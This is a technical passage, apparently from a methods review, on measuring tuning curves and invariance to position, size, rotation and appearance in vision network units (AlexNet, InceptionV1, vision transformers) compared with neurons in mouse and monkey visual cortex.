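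The team then tested the models with outlines from bird photographs, filling the bird and its background with gratings. Almost all the model neurons (99.1%) responded most to an image containing a boundary. For 39.2%, the gratings on either side of the best boundary differed only in frequency, and for 38.3% they differed in both frequency and orientation. Most simulated classical cells responded most to a single grating, so the stimulus set alone does not explain the result. But the researchers ran this test only in the models, so it is weaker evidence about living neurons than the experiments with the computed images.

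Ding and colleagues say the mouse neurons closely parallel the high-low frequency detectors. Both tend to prefer fine detail in one part of the receptive field and coarse detail in the other, and both could help find the edges of objects. They differ mainly in the coarse part. In InceptionV1, the low-frequency factor responds to coarse texture in general, and its weights nearly mirror those of the high-frequency factor. In the mouse neurons, the part that usually prefers low frequencies needs a specific pattern in a specific place. The variable part only tends to prefer higher frequencies, and 4.8% of the neurons showed the reverse.

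Showing the two-texture stimulus to both the mouse neurons and the network units would make the comparison more direct. Shifting the coarse texture while keeping the border still should weaken the response of a typical two-part mouse neuron but affect a high-low frequency detector much less.

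## Testing whether a unit ignores position, size, rotation and appearance

A tuning curve for orientation or spatial frequency describes a unit's preference under one set of conditions. It doesn't show whether the preference stays the same when the stimulus changes position, size, rotation or colour, and an experimenter who averages responses over those changes loses that information. To test for invariance, the experimenter presents the same stimuli under each condition and compares the separate sets of responses.

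### Response size and ranking

Suppose a unit's responses to a star, a square and a disc at the centre of its receptive field are 10, 5 and 1. The experimenter then shows the same shapes to the left and right of the centre.

| Position | Star | Square | Disc | Mean response | Correlation with centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 10 | 5 | 1 | 5.3 | 1 |
| Left | 1 | 5 | 10 | 5.3 | −0.99 |
| Right | 5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 1 |

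The unit's preference reverses when the shapes shift to the left. When they shift to the right, it still prefers the star to the square and the square to the disc, in the same proportions. The mean response changes only with the shift to the right, so judging by the mean alone would suggest that the unit ignores the shift to the left.

The correlation is

$$r = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(p_1, p_2)}{\mathrm{SD}(p_1)\,\mathrm{SD}(p_2)}$$

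where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the lists of responses at two positions. Researchers often use it to judge whether a unit keeps its ranking, although it is slightly stricter than that. If the responses changed from (10, 5, 1) to (10, 2, 1), the order would be the same but $r$ would be 0.94. A rank correlation, which uses only the order, would still be 1.

Adding the same amount to every response also leaves the correlation unchanged. The responses (19, 14, 10) correlate perfectly with (10, 5, 1), but the star evokes less than twice the disc's response in the first set and ten times in the second. Selectivity can therefore be much weaker even when the correlation is high, so the correlation should be reported alongside the responses.

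The measure that matters depends on how later stages use the unit's output. A later unit that fires only when its input is at least 6 would not respond to the star on the right, even though the ranking there is perfect. A classifier that compares many units could still identify the star if all their responses halved.

### Curvature tuning in AlexNet

Many neurons in V4 respond to a particular curvature at a particular place on an object's outline, such as a sharp point at the upper left, and keep this preference when the object moves. Pospisil and colleagues asked whether any unit in AlexNet does both. They fitted each unit's responses to the 362 V4 shapes with a model that physiologists developed for these neurons.

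Each point on a shape's outline has a curvature $c$, from −1 for a sharp notch to 1 for a sharp projection, and an angular position $a$, which is its direction from the shape's centre. The model predicts the response to shape $i$ as

$$R_i = k \max_j \left[ e^{-(c_{ij}-\mu_c)^2/2\sigma_c^2}\; e^{-(a_{ij}-\mu_a)^2/2\sigma_a^2} \right]$$

where $j$ runs over the points on the outline. The two factors are bell-shaped tuning curves, one for curvature and one for angular position. Multiplying them means that a point has to match both preferences to score highly, and taking the maximum means that only the best-matching point counts. The constant $k$ sets the overall scale.

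For unit 113 in the second convolutional layer (Conv2-113), the fitted peaks were at $\mu_c$ = 1 and $\mu_a$ = 135°, with widths of about 0.39 and 23°. In the model, a sharp projection at the upper left gives the full response. The same projection at 180° gives 15% of that response, and a blunter bulge at the upper left with a curvature of 0.4 gives 31%. The correlation between the predicted and actual responses was a little under 0.8, and the eight shapes that produced the unit's strongest responses all had a sharp projection at the upper left.

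The team tried 16 values for each of the model's four tuning parameters, or 65,536 combinations, and kept the best fit for each unit. Some of those combinations might fit by luck, so they also shuffled each unit's responses among the shapes and fitted the model again. They report that 99% of the shuffled units had correlations below 0.07, while 99% of the real ones had correlations above it. That threshold is puzzlingly low, because even one fixed model should exceed 0.07 in roughly 9% of shuffles of 362 responses, and the best of many models should do so more often. Still, a correlation near 0.8 is far higher than shuffling could plausibly produce.

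Scores also depended on training. In a version of AlexNet with random weights, only about 14% of units scored above 0.5, and none scored as high as the trained network's highest-scoring units. Number tuning, by contrast, was at least as common in untrained networks as in trained ones.

The comparison with living cells used earlier recordings from 109 V4 neurons. Their median correlation with the model was 0.48, slightly below the medians for AlexNet's layers from Conv2 upwards, although the best neuron (0.80) had a higher correlation than any unit. Trial-to-trial noise lowers a neuron's correlation, and after the team corrected for it, the V4 median was higher than that of any layer.

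The model describes only part of V4 tuning, so a good fit shows only that a unit shares that part. Mehrani and Tsotsos (2023), in *Learning a Model of Shape Selectivity in V4 Cells*, fitted the responses of the same 109 neurons with a model in which many parts of the outline could excite or inhibit a cell. The median correlation was 0.60 on shapes not used for fitting, and dropped to 0.52 when they allowed only excitation. They concluded that V4 neurons combine several parts of a shape, with substantial inhibition. The simpler model cannot represent this combination or the inhibition because it takes only the best-matching point.

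Pospisil and colleagues also matched each neuron directly to the most similar AlexNet unit, without using the curvature model. On held-out shapes, the curvature model predicted 56 of the 109 neurons better and an AlexNet unit predicted the other 53 better, but the difference was significant for only 21 neurons. The best-matching units therefore did about as well as the physiologists' model.

### What happens when the shapes move

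To test tolerance for position, the team moved the whole set of shapes horizontally in two-pixel steps. At each position, they correlated the responses with those at the centre. They also measured the overall response size, using the square root of the sum of squared responses because some responses were negative.

Conv2-113 failed this test. With the shapes 13 pixels left of centre, its overall response was still 87% of the maximum, but the correlation between its responses there and at the centre was close to zero. Anyone who plotted only the response size would have seen a broad, fairly flat curve and concluded that the unit detects a sharp projection wherever it falls.

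Clipping could account for a small part of the change, because the unit's receptive field is at most 51 pixels wide and a 32-pixel shape centred 13 pixels from the middle extends 3 or 4 pixels beyond the edge. The unit's responses to photographs suggest a better explanation, which is that it detects lines at one orientation. The image patches that excited it most contained such lines, and the patches that suppressed it most had texture running roughly at right angles to them. Shapes that taper to a point at the upper left have long edges in the preferred direction, and when the shapes are centred, those edges lie where the unit is most sensitive. After a shift, a different part of each outline lies there, so the ranking changes. The curvature model had described the shapes that happened to contain the right line rather than the feature the unit detects.

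To summarize each unit in one number, the team generalized the correlation to all pairs of positions:

$$TI = \frac{\sum_{i \neq j} \mathrm{Cov}(p_i, p_j)}{\sum_{i \neq j} \mathrm{SD}(p_i)\,\mathrm{SD}(p_j)}$$

where $p_i$ is the list of responses at position $i$. The score is 1 if each position merely scales the whole list up or down, and 0 if the responses at different positions are uncorrelated. It therefore measures whether the pattern of preferences survives, and says nothing about whether the responses stay the same size.

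The formula gives more weight to positions where the responses vary more. Suppose the responses are (10, 5, 1) at the centre, (5, 2.5, 0.5) a little to the right, and (0.1, 0.5, 1) near the edge. The three pairwise correlations are 1, −0.99 and −0.99, which average −0.33, but $TI$ is 0.54 because the responses near the edge are weak. This weighting stops tiny responses from dominating the result, but it can hide a reversed preference at the edge of the receptive field.

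Conv2-113 scored 0.70, even though the team calculated the score only for positions where every shape fitted inside the receptive field, which excludes the 13-pixel shift. Unit 3591 in FC7, the second-last layer, scored about 0.9, and its ranking of the shapes held across shifts larger than the shapes. The curvature model fitted this unit as well as it fitted Conv2-113. The unit responded most to shapes with a slight concavity near the top. The photographs that excited it most showed starfish and upright ears like a rabbit's, which is consistent with tuning for a dip between two projections.

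Of all the units in AlexNet, FC7-3591 came closest to combining the best curvature fit and the best position tolerance found in V4. But the shapes excite units in this layer much less than photographs do, so nobody knows whether FC7-3591 would keep the same tolerance when it responds strongly. Also, no single V4 neuron had both the best fit and the best tolerance. The best curvature score came from the 109 neurons, and the best tolerance score (0.97) came from a separate study of 39 neurons, each tested with up to 56 shapes at three to five positions.

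The shapes did better in Conv3 and Conv4, although the best photograph still excited the units most like V4 neurons there about twice as much as the best shape. From Conv3 to Conv5, the photographs that most excited such units were often consistent with a preference for an object's boundary. One Conv3 unit preferred the rounded lower edges of light objects, especially dogs' paws, and one Conv5 unit preferred upward points such as wolves' ears and steeples. The median tolerance for shifts matched or exceeded that of the V4 neurons only in Conv5 and the three layers above it. With random weights, very few units in the last three layers reached the median score of the same layers after training.

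### Size, rotation and occlusion

Neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, the area beyond V4, respond to whole objects, and many tolerate changes in position and size. *Similarities and differences between stimulus tuning in the inferotemporal visual cortex* (Tripp, 2016) compared published recordings from this area with the last three layers of AlexNet and VGG-16, a deeper image classifier.

Units in the networks and neurons in the brain responded to similarly wide ranges of sizes. Tripp measured each range as the ratio of the largest to the smallest size that evoked at least half the peak response, in octaves (doublings of size). The most common value was about 1 octave in AlexNet and 1.5 in the neurons, and a few units and neurons reached 4 or more.

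Size and shape interacted more in the networks. Many units ranked six shapes in a similar way at three different sizes, but only a small minority had one preferred size for all the shapes. A unit can rank shapes similarly at each size and still prefer different sizes for different shapes. Suppose a unit responds to three shapes with 10, 5 and 2 when they are small, and with 12, 5.5 and 1 when they are large. The correlation between the two sizes is 0.999, but the unit responds more to the first two shapes when they are large and more to the third when it is small. A size-tuning curve measured with the first shape would therefore be wrong for the third.

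Tripp compared the networks with one published neuron whose preferred size was the same for every shape. It was presented as a typical example, but researchers tend to choose clear cases as examples, so the gap between the networks and ordinary neurons may be smaller than this comparison suggests. The comparison for position is firmer because it also includes data from a larger population. The networks' correlations across positions were similar to an example neuron's and to the population averages.

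Rotation gave the clearest mismatch between network units and inferotemporal neurons. Most of the neurons respond best around a single angle as an object rotates, with a roughly bell-shaped curve. Most of the units had curves with several peaks, both when Tripp rotated photographs in the image plane and when he rotated 3D models of a scooter, a head and a bent wire. In one layer of AlexNet, several curves for the wire had two narrow peaks, which he suggested might come from training on mirrored copies of the photographs. A curve with several peaks has no single preferred angle or width, and testing only a few angles could make it look flat.

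Tripp then hid parts of outlined shapes behind black squares. As more of each shape was hidden, the units, like the neurons, responded less but tended to keep the same order of preference among the shapes. The networks' responses shrank much more than the neurons' did. With half the image covered, the average response of the strongest VGG-16 units was minimal and almost the same for every shape.

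Part of this loss comes from the stimuli. The shapes and the squares were both black, so the network couldn't use colour to tell them apart, whereas the monkeys had seen the shape appear after the squares. When Tripp made the shapes red, the responses fell less. Blurring the squares, to imitate moving ones in the monkey experiment, also reduced the loss and brought AlexNet's responses close to those of the neurons. The result with black squares therefore measures sensitivity to a particular kind of occluder as well as to missing parts.

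Adding a second object tests whether a unit's response to the first depends on what surrounds it. If a neuron responds with 10 to one object and 2 to another, its response to both together is usually close to the average, 6. The network units varied more, and their responses typically fell between the average and the sum, here between 6 and 12. A tuning curve measured with isolated objects would therefore predict responses to a crowded scene less reliably for these units than for the neurons.

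### Why convolution and pooling are not enough

Because the units in a convolutional channel share their weights, people often assume that such networks ignore position by design. What shared weights provide is equivariance:

$$F(\tau x) = \tau F(x)$$

where $F$ is the channel's map of activations and $\tau$ shifts either the image or the map. Invariance would require $F(\tau x) = F(x)$.

Pooling, which combines several neighbouring responses, can make a unit less sensitive to position and size. In a small demonstration in *Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina* (2026), a single fixed template matched a set of shifted and resized patterns with an average score of 0.27. Taking the best match from 45 shifted and resized copies of the template raised the score to 0.72. This takes more computation and risks false matches. For example, a detector that took the best match over all rotations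 would confuse a 6 with a 9.

The first obstacle to exact equivariance is stride, the number of positions a layer moves between one output and the next. Suppose a channel's response to a thin line is 10 at the line's position, 4 at each adjacent position, and 0 elsewhere, and the next layer reads only every second position. If the line falls on a position that the next layer reads, the values around the line are 0, 10, 0. If the line moves by one pixel, they become 4, 4, so the largest value drops from 10 to 4.

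Taking the maximum over three neighbouring positions before skipping, as AlexNet does, preserves the largest value, but the pattern of values still depends on the line's position. The values are 4, 10, 4 for the first line position and 0, 10, 10, 0 for the second. A unit in the next layer that subtracts the responses on either side from the middle one would get 10 − 4 − 4 = 2 in the first case and 10 − 0 − 10 = 0 in the second.

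These are examples of aliasing, in which sampling a signal too coarsely makes fine detail look like a different, coarser pattern. Michaeli and Soudry (2025) point out in *Alias-Free ViT* that rectification and other nonlinear steps can also cause aliasing, because they add detail too fine for the existing grid. The standard remedy is to smooth a map before sampling it more coarsely, and to apply nonlinear steps on a finer grid before smoothing the result.

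In AlexNet, the strides multiply to 16 pixels by Conv3. Away from the image borders, the pattern of Conv5 activity is certain to move unchanged only when the image shifts by a multiple of 16 pixels. An experimenter who tested only shifts of 16 and 32 pixels would find perfect equivariance and miss any departures from it at the shifts in between.

Image borders cause a different problem because convolution windows near the edge extend past the image, where AlexNet fills in zeros. A Conv5 receptive field spans 163 pixels of the image's 227-pixel width, so only the central 5 × 5 units of the 13 × 13 grid are unaffected by this padding. The responses of the other 144 units in each channel depend partly on where the edge is. A stimulus near the edge can also lose part of its outline.

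The last layers of AlexNet do not share weights across positions. A unit in FC6 has a separate weight for each of the 6 × 6 positions in each of 256 channels, and nothing in the architecture makes the weights at different positions similar. Any similarity has to come from training, which is consistent with the low tolerance scores that Pospisil and colleagues found in the untrained network. In their preliminary analyses, units with more uniform weights across positions tended to have higher scores, though this relationship was weaker in the higher layers.

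### Patches and shortcuts in newer networks

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and combines information across patches. Moving an object by a few pixels changes the contents of many patches. *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers* (2026) treats this grid as a source of aliasing separate from the strides inside convolutional networks. Standard transformers also add a code for each patch's location. Michaeli and Soudry note that these codes break equivariance even when the object moves by exactly one patch.

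One study measured the percentage of times that XCiT, a transformer that starts with a few convolutional layers, kept the same prediction after a random shift of the image. Pixels shifted off one side reappeared on the other, which removed the effect of borders. The study also tested the worst whole-pixel shift for each image.

| Version of XCiT-Nano | Accuracy | Same prediction, whole-pixel shift | Same prediction, half-pixel shift | Accuracy at the worst whole-pixel shift |
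|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.4 | 83.7 | 82.0 | 50.9 |
| Adaptive sampling | 68.4 | 100 | 87.5 | 68.4 |
| Alias-free | 70.5 | 99.2 | 98.7 | 69.9 |

Adaptive sampling chooses which positions to keep based on the image's content instead of always keeping the same ones. A network that uses it makes the same predictions after whole-pixel shifts, but an eighth of its predictions still change after half-pixel shifts. Tests therefore have to include shifts by fractions of a pixel, which are easy to produce with drawn stimuli. The original network's accuracy at the worst shift was almost 20 points below its ordinary accuracy. Averaging over shifts would hide this loss.

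These numbers describe the final prediction, so they are only indirect evidence about any one unit. A prediction can stay the same while many units change, or flip because of a small change when the decision was close.

*What DINO saw* (2026) tested a model's internal features more directly. It transformed an image, extracted features from the transformer DINOv2, reversed the transformation on the feature map, and passed the result to a simple classifier that labels each region of an image. The classifier's overlap with the correct regions was 0.762 without a transformation and 0.760 after a wrap-around shift. It fell to 0.476 when the image was upside down and 0.456 after a quarter-turn.

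The experiment tested equivariance rather than invariance, because it put the features back in their original places. DINOv2's features largely moved with the image when it was shifted but changed when it was rotated. *What DINO saw* explains that the classifier had probably learned to ignore information about position, so the features could still contain plenty of it despite the shift result.

Some analyses average over position, so they can't show whether a unit ignores it. *IRIS* (2026), for example, measures orientation tuning in vision transformers by averaging each unit's response over all image patches. This gives a simple orientation curve, but a unit that responds in only one corner could produce a curve of the same shape as one that responds everywhere. To test tolerance for position, an experimenter would have to record the unit's response at each patch separately while shifting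 the stimulus, both by whole patches and by less than a patch.

In *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, Longon (2025) tested whether individual channels in ResNet18, an image classifier, ignore size. Each block of layers in this network adds its input to its result, so a channel's output is the sum of an earlier version and a later one. Longon proposed that the earlier version often detects a small copy of a pattern and the later version a larger copy, so their sum would respond to both.

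He optimized one image for the channel at the block's input and another for the same channel in the block's result before the addition. A channel passed if doubling the size of the first image increased the later version's response, and if the two images produced final responses within a factor of 1.5 of each other. In two of the middle blocks, about 18% of the channels passed (23 in one and 46 in the other).

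The second condition measures the response at only two sizes. Suppose the two versions have bell-shaped size curves one octave apart, each with a $\sigma$ of 0.3 octaves. Their sum is equally high at both peaks but half as high midway between them, so the channel could pass the test despite responding poorly to intermediate sizes. The test also doesn't compare different patterns, so it can't show whether a channel ranks them the same way at each size. Testing several patterns at five or six sizes would address both problems.

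Longon also replaced the activations of the passing channels with their averages. This lowered the network's accuracy on enlarged photographs, relative to its accuracy on normal-size ones, more than doing the same to randomly chosen channels. The effect was consistent but small, and he notes that other parts of the network may also contribute to size tolerance.

All of these tests start with a change that the experimenter thought of. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) instead searches for images that differ as much as possible from a reference image while preserving a unit's response. The results differed greatly depending on whether the search maximized the difference in an early or a late stage of the network. Such a search can suggest changes to test, but the experimenter still needs a controlled sweep to identify which part of each change the unit ignores.

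### Outlines, fills and surfaces

Filling in an outline changes the shape's surface as well as its edge. *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (2018) used outline drawings because their texture is the same inside and outside the contour. A unit that responds equally to a filled shape and its outline is unlikely to depend on the fill. The curve detectors in InceptionV1 passed this kind of test. The AlexNet study used only solid white shapes, so its curvature and position scores do not show whether the units would also tolerate a change of fill.

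Popovkina (2017), in *Neural encoding of object properties and task-dependent changes*, found that most neurons in V4 changed their response when she removed a shape's interior, contrary to prominent models based only on boundaries. *Neural Encoding of Edge and Surface Properties in Macaque Visual Area V4* (2026), a master's thesis, extended the comparison to five versions of each shape: solid, two degrees of blurred fill, a double outline and a single outline. It used 73 combinations of shape and rotation and recorded 154 neurons in one monkey.

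Of these neurons, 69 responded differently depending on the fill, including 33 that preferred filled shapes and 27 that preferred outlines. But 71% of them ranked the shapes significantly similarly in at least one comparison between a filled and an outlined version. These neurons therefore failed the test that compares response sizes, but many passed the one that compares rankings.

The second result is weaker than it sounds, because a neuron needed only one significant comparison out of several to count. Only 34.8% of the 69 neurons were consistent in all ten comparisons between versions, and 26.1% were consistent in none. The average rank correlation between filled and outlined versions was also low, at 0.35. However, it was just as low (0.32) between two filled or two outlined versions, so recording noise or the blurring may explain much of the low correlation. A deterministic network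 has no recording noise, so a low correlation between filled and outlined versions there would reflect a real change in the unit's preferences.

Appearance includes texture and shading as well as outlines and solid fills. *Integrative characterization of the topography of V4 neural codes using deep learning* (2025) used a network trained to predict V4 responses and varied texture and shading while controlling the outline. At one site, adding texture raised the predicted response to flat shapes, while at another, the predicted response was higher for shapes shaded to look solid. These are predictions for only two sites, each covering about 100 neurons, so they don't show how common such effects are. They do suggest that experimenters should test texture and shading separately instead of treating a change of colour or fill as a test of appearance in general.

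### Wording the claim

Pospisil and colleagues observe that there is no standard way to quantify invariance in networks, and that the choice of measure can change the answer. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a measure in 2009, in *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*. According to Pospisil and colleagues, Shang and colleagues used it in 2016 on a network similar to AlexNet and found that invariance increased weakly and unevenly from layer to layer. Shen and colleagues used the same measure with other stimuli that year and found no systematic trend in their version of AlexNet. The AlexNet shape study used a correlation-based score and found a steady increase in tolerance for position. These results do not necessarily conflict, because the measures, stimuli and transformations differed.

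"FC7-3591 is position-invariant" is therefore too vague. A better statement is that the unit largely kept its ranking of 362 solid white shapes, 32 pixels across, when they moved horizontally on a black background. This includes the measure and the properties held fixed, but it should also include the largest shift, the step size and how the strength of the response changed over that range. For Conv2-113, the equivalent statement is that a 13-pixel shift left the overall response at 87% of its maximum but removed the correlation between the unit's ranking of the shapes there and its ranking at the centre.

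The report should include the worst condition as well as the average. It should also show that the unit responds to the stimuli, because a unit that outputs zero for every shape at every position has a constant response. That unit's ranking is undefined because the standard deviations in the formula are zero.

Testing position at one size and size at one position does not show that a unit tolerates changes in both at once. An experimenter who did not test the combinations should state that the shapes stayed centred when their size changed and stayed the same size when they moved.

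## What a tuning curve adds to an optimized image

In a test of invariance, as in any sweep, the experimenter first chooses a property to vary. Optimizing an image doesn't require that choice, and the search can change every pixel, so it may produce a pattern nobody would have thought to draw. That is a good reason to run the search first.

A sweep adds the width and slope of the peak, any suppression, and the response to stimuli that resemble the preferred feature, such as angles for a curve detector. If many units receive the same stimuli, their curves can also be compared on the same axis, which is how researchers found the gaps in the curve family. A viewer can estimate the preferred orientations of ten units from their optimized images, but not the range of orientations each unit covers.

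### Two units with the same optimized image

Suppose two units look for the same striped pattern. Let $m$ be the match between an image and this pattern: 1 for the pattern itself, 0 for a blank image, and −1 for the pattern with light and dark swapped. The pre-activations are

$$z_A = 10m \qquad\qquad z_B = 40m - 30$$

Both units' responses increase with $m$, so a search over images of fixed overall magnitude finds the same image and the same maximum response, 10, for each. We therefore can't distinguish the units by either the image or the maximum.

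Suppose also that turning the pattern by an angle $\theta$ changes the match to $\cos 2\theta$. The table gives the pre-activations, and rectification sets the negative ones to 0.

| Stimulus | Match | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern at the preferred orientation | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Turned by 15° | 0.87 | 8.7 | 4.6 |
| Turned by 30° | 0.5 | 5 | −10 |
| Preferred orientation, half the contrast | 0.5 | 5 | −10 |
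| Blank image | 0 | 0 | −30 |
| Turned by 90° | −1 | −10 | −70 |

The half-width is 30° for unit A and about 14.5° for unit B. Someone who had seen only the optimized image would predict the same response from both units to a faint or tilted pattern, and would be wrong about at least one unit. The half-width also affects how many units are needed to cover every orientation. With three units like A, spaced 60° apart, at least one would respond to any orientation with at least half its maximum, while the same coverage would take seven units like B.

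The curves still don't show how often either unit fires on natural images. If the match were normally distributed across natural image patches, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.25, unit A would fire for half of the patches and unit B for about one in 740. With a standard deviation of 0.5, unit B would fire for about 7%. Finding the actual rates requires a sample of natural images.

Both methods can also miss a second function, because the search stops at one peak and the sweep stays on one axis.

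### Every tuning curve as a slice through a landscape

All possible images can be pictured as points on a map with one dimension per pixel value, where the height of the ground is the unit's activation. An optimized image is a peak, though perhaps not the highest, and a tuning curve is the height profile along one path. Wang and Ponce (2022), in *Tuning landscapes of the ventral stream*, tested the idea that all classic tuning curves are profiles of this kind.

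Wang and Ponce studied monkey neurons in areas from V1, the first visual area of the cortex, up to the inferotemporal cortex. For each neuron, they searched a generative model's images for a peak in the response, as in their later study, and then measured responses to a regular grid of images around it. The neurons had smooth, bell-shaped tuning over a wide range of image changes, and their tuning landscapes differed systematically between areas. From a model of these differences, Wang and Ponce inferred that neurons in higher areas are tuned to more dimensions. They suggest that a visual neuron signals how far an image is from a prototype.

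The bell shape by itself is weak evidence for this, because the ground falls away from a smooth summit in every direction. For a small step $\alpha$ along any straight path from the peak,

$$r(\alpha) \approx r(0) - \tfrac{1}{2}\kappa\,\alpha^2$$

where $\kappa$ is the curvature in that direction. The informative results are how far from the peak the bell shape continues and how $\kappa$ varies between directions. A direction with 100 times the curvature gives a curve one-tenth as wide.

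In *Charting the Landscape of Ventral Stream Neural Code on Generative Image Manifolds*, Wang (2023) calculated these curvatures for five units in each of AlexNet's eight layers and found that they spanned four to nine orders of magnitude. Part of this range comes from the generator, since some directions in its input space hardly change the image, and a flat curve along one of them is not evidence about the unit. The comparison between layers is more informative because the generator was the same throughout. Units in the first layer were sharply tuned along only a few directions, while units in the last three layers were sharply tuned along many.

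The optimized image depends on which images the search can produce. In their 2026 study, Wang and Ponce ran two searches for each recording site, one using the texture generator DeePSim and the other the object generator BigGAN. For sites in V1, the DeePSim search significantly raised the firing rate in all ten experiments, and the BigGAN search did so in none. In the inferotemporal cortex, the two did about equally well (67 and 65 successes in 106 experiments). At one site there, they produced a brown curved surface and a bird on grass, which evoked similar firing rates. Wang and Ponce think such pairs share a local feature, in this case a curved edge. The regions that mattered most to the response overlapped more for images from the same site than for images from different sites, but only slightly (a median correlation of 0.13, compared with 0.004).

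### How the path changes the curve

The same study measured responses along 1,088 axes running through the end points of BigGAN searches. Of the significantly tuned curves, 52% were bell-shaped and 12% were ramps when the search had raised the firing rate strongly, compared with 25% and 36% when it had not. A ramp may therefore be part of a bell-shaped curve whose peak lies beyond the tested range, so it is risky to conclude from a short sweep that a unit responds more the larger the stimulus.

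Tsai and Cox (2015), in *Measuring and Understanding Sensory Representations within Deep Networks*, proposed a way to choose paths without naming a property. They first search for the best image $\hat{x}$ of fixed magnitude. Then, at each of five distances $\delta$ from it, they search for the image with the highest response and the image with the lowest:

$$x^{+}_{\delta} = \arg\max_x f(x), \qquad x^{-}_{\delta} = \arg\min_x f(x), \qquad \text{with } \|x\| = 1,\ \langle x, \hat{x}\rangle = \cos\delta$$

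The distances run from 18° to 90°, measured as angles between images treated as lists of numbers. The first set of images traces the flattest path away from the peak, and the second traces the steepest. The method uses the unit's responses but not its gradients, so it could in principle work on living neurons too.

For a unit that computes a plain weighted sum, Tsai and Cox note that both paths give the same curve, $\cos\delta$. The gap between the paths therefore shows how far a unit departs from a weighted sum. Take a unit that ignores the phase of a grating:

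$$f(x) = (x \cdot u)^2 + (x \cdot v)^2$$

where $u$ is a striped pattern and $v$ is the same pattern shifted by a quarter of a cycle. Its best image can be $u$, which is also the best image for the weighted sum $x \cdot u$. At a distance of 60° from $u$, the weighted sum always gives 0.5. The phase-insensitive unit still gives 1 if the path leads towards $v$, but only 0.25 if it leads towards a pattern unrelated to both. One sweep would show perfect invariance and another would show tuning sharper than the weighted sum's, and both would be correct.

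### Images that evoke the same response

A contour line on the map joins images that evoke equal responses. The full set of such images is called a level set. Wang and Ponce (2022), in *On the Level Sets and Invariance of Neural Tuning Landscapes*, used level sets to study which image changes leave the responses of neurons and units unchanged. They drew 21 contours on each of 90 maps from monkey neurons. For one inferotemporal neuron, the contour at 80% of the maximum ran through images of a round object whose colour varied around the full colour circle.

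This colour invariance is less impressive than it looks, because any smooth landscape has contours of equal response, so every neuron ignores some changes to its preferred image. Most contours, unlike this one, had no simple description, and Wang and Ponce suspect that nameable changes such as rotation are a small fraction of those a neuron ignores. A list of passed invariance tests may therefore reflect which changes the experimenter could name as much as it reflects the unit's properties.

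For artificial units they used a ResNet50 trained to resist small adversarial changes to its input. They chose 60 units in each of six layers and ran 792,000 searches for images that evoke a chosen response $c$:

$$\arg\min_z\; \big|f(G(z)) - c\big| + \beta\, D\big(G(z), I^*\big)$$

Here $G$ is the image generator, $I^*$ is the unit's optimized image and $D$ measures an image's perceptual difference from $I^*$. A positive $\beta$ favours images close to $I^*$, and a negative $\beta$ favours distant ones. Some searches started at $I^*$ and others at random points.

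In every layer, the searches from random points found images farther from $I^*$ than the local searches did. They were about 1.5 or 1.6 times as far away in two of the middle layers, and the ratio was larger in higher layers. Wang and Ponce conclude that these landscapes have several separate peaks. Their conclusion assumes that a local search can reach every image connected to its starting point, since a search that got stuck would produce the same gap. Even without that assumption, images very different from the optimized one can evoke the same response, and a sweep around the optimized image would miss them.

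They also compared the distances from a single peak to the farthest and nearest images on the contour around it. In the second-to-last layer, the ratio of these distances averaged 1.77, so the response fell at roughly similar rates in all directions. The ratio was much larger in the middle layers. One well-chosen curve may therefore roughly indicate the local tuning width of a unit near the output, but for a middle-layer unit the measured width depends heavily on which property the experimenter varied.

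### Searching for tuning dimensions automatically

Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, tried to find useful axes from a layer's activations. Their method has three steps:

- record all the channels at one random position in each of a million ImageNet photographs;
- use a standard statistical method to find a few directions that account for much of the variation in these activations;
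- optimize an image for each of several points along each direction, and look at what changes.

Dey and colleagues tested the method on 28 artificial filters that differed in frequency, angle and phase. Independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions, recovered all three properties. Principal component analysis, which requires the directions to be perpendicular, missed angle. Two other methods recovered none of the properties. In the first two layers of InceptionV1, independent component analysis with 16 components found every property they had expected from an earlier catalogue of the units, including four colour contrasts.

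The match with the catalogue is less independent than it seems, because a person has to name what changes in each row of images, and these people knew what they hoped to see, a danger Dey and colleagues acknowledge. They also had no clear expectations for the higher layers, where an automatic method would be most useful. The method is better suited to suggesting the horizontal axis of a tuning curve than to replacing the curve, because the directions describe a whole layer and an experimenter would still have to run a sweep to find out how any one unit responds along them.

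### The low end of the response range

A search for the maximum ignores what suppresses a unit. Gondur, Stan and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Tails*, looked at both ends of the range in V4. They measured the skewness of each neuron's responses to photographs,

$$\text{skewness} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{x_i - \bar{x}}{\sigma}\right)^3$$

which is near 0 when strong and weak responses are equally extreme, and about 2 or more when a few strong responses stand out from a mass of weak ones. The median was 0.87 for 219 V4 neurons and 2.06 for units in a middle layer of ResNet50. In a late layer of the network it was 4.43.

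Low skewness doesn't prove that particular images suppress a neuron, so Gondur and colleagues tested this. They trained a model of each neuron, used it to screen 500,000 photographs, and showed the monkey the ten with the highest predicted responses and the ten with the lowest, which they call anti-preferred. The high group typically evoked responses at the 98.5th percentile of those to random photographs, and the low group at the 5.5th percentile. The low group also evoked less firing than the grey screen that followed. The grey screen came immediately after each image, so a rebound after suppression could exaggerate that last difference. Many anti-preferred images had features as vivid as those in the preferred images, so they were not simply dull.

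Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, found the same pattern in V1 and V4 using digital twins of the recorded neurons. They kept the 443 V1 and 205 V4 neurons whose twins were accurate enough and predicted each neuron's response to 1.2 million photographs. Many neurons had one feature that raised their firing and another that lowered it. These neurons tended to fire more at rest, which makes sense because a nearly silent neuron has little firing to suppress. Their responses also changed gradually between the two features. To examine this in V4, the researchers placed about 200,000 rendered images on a plane according to their similarity to a neuron's best and worst images. The response of an example neuron with two such features depended on both similarities, while the response of a neuron that responded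 to only a few images depended mainly on similarity to the best one.

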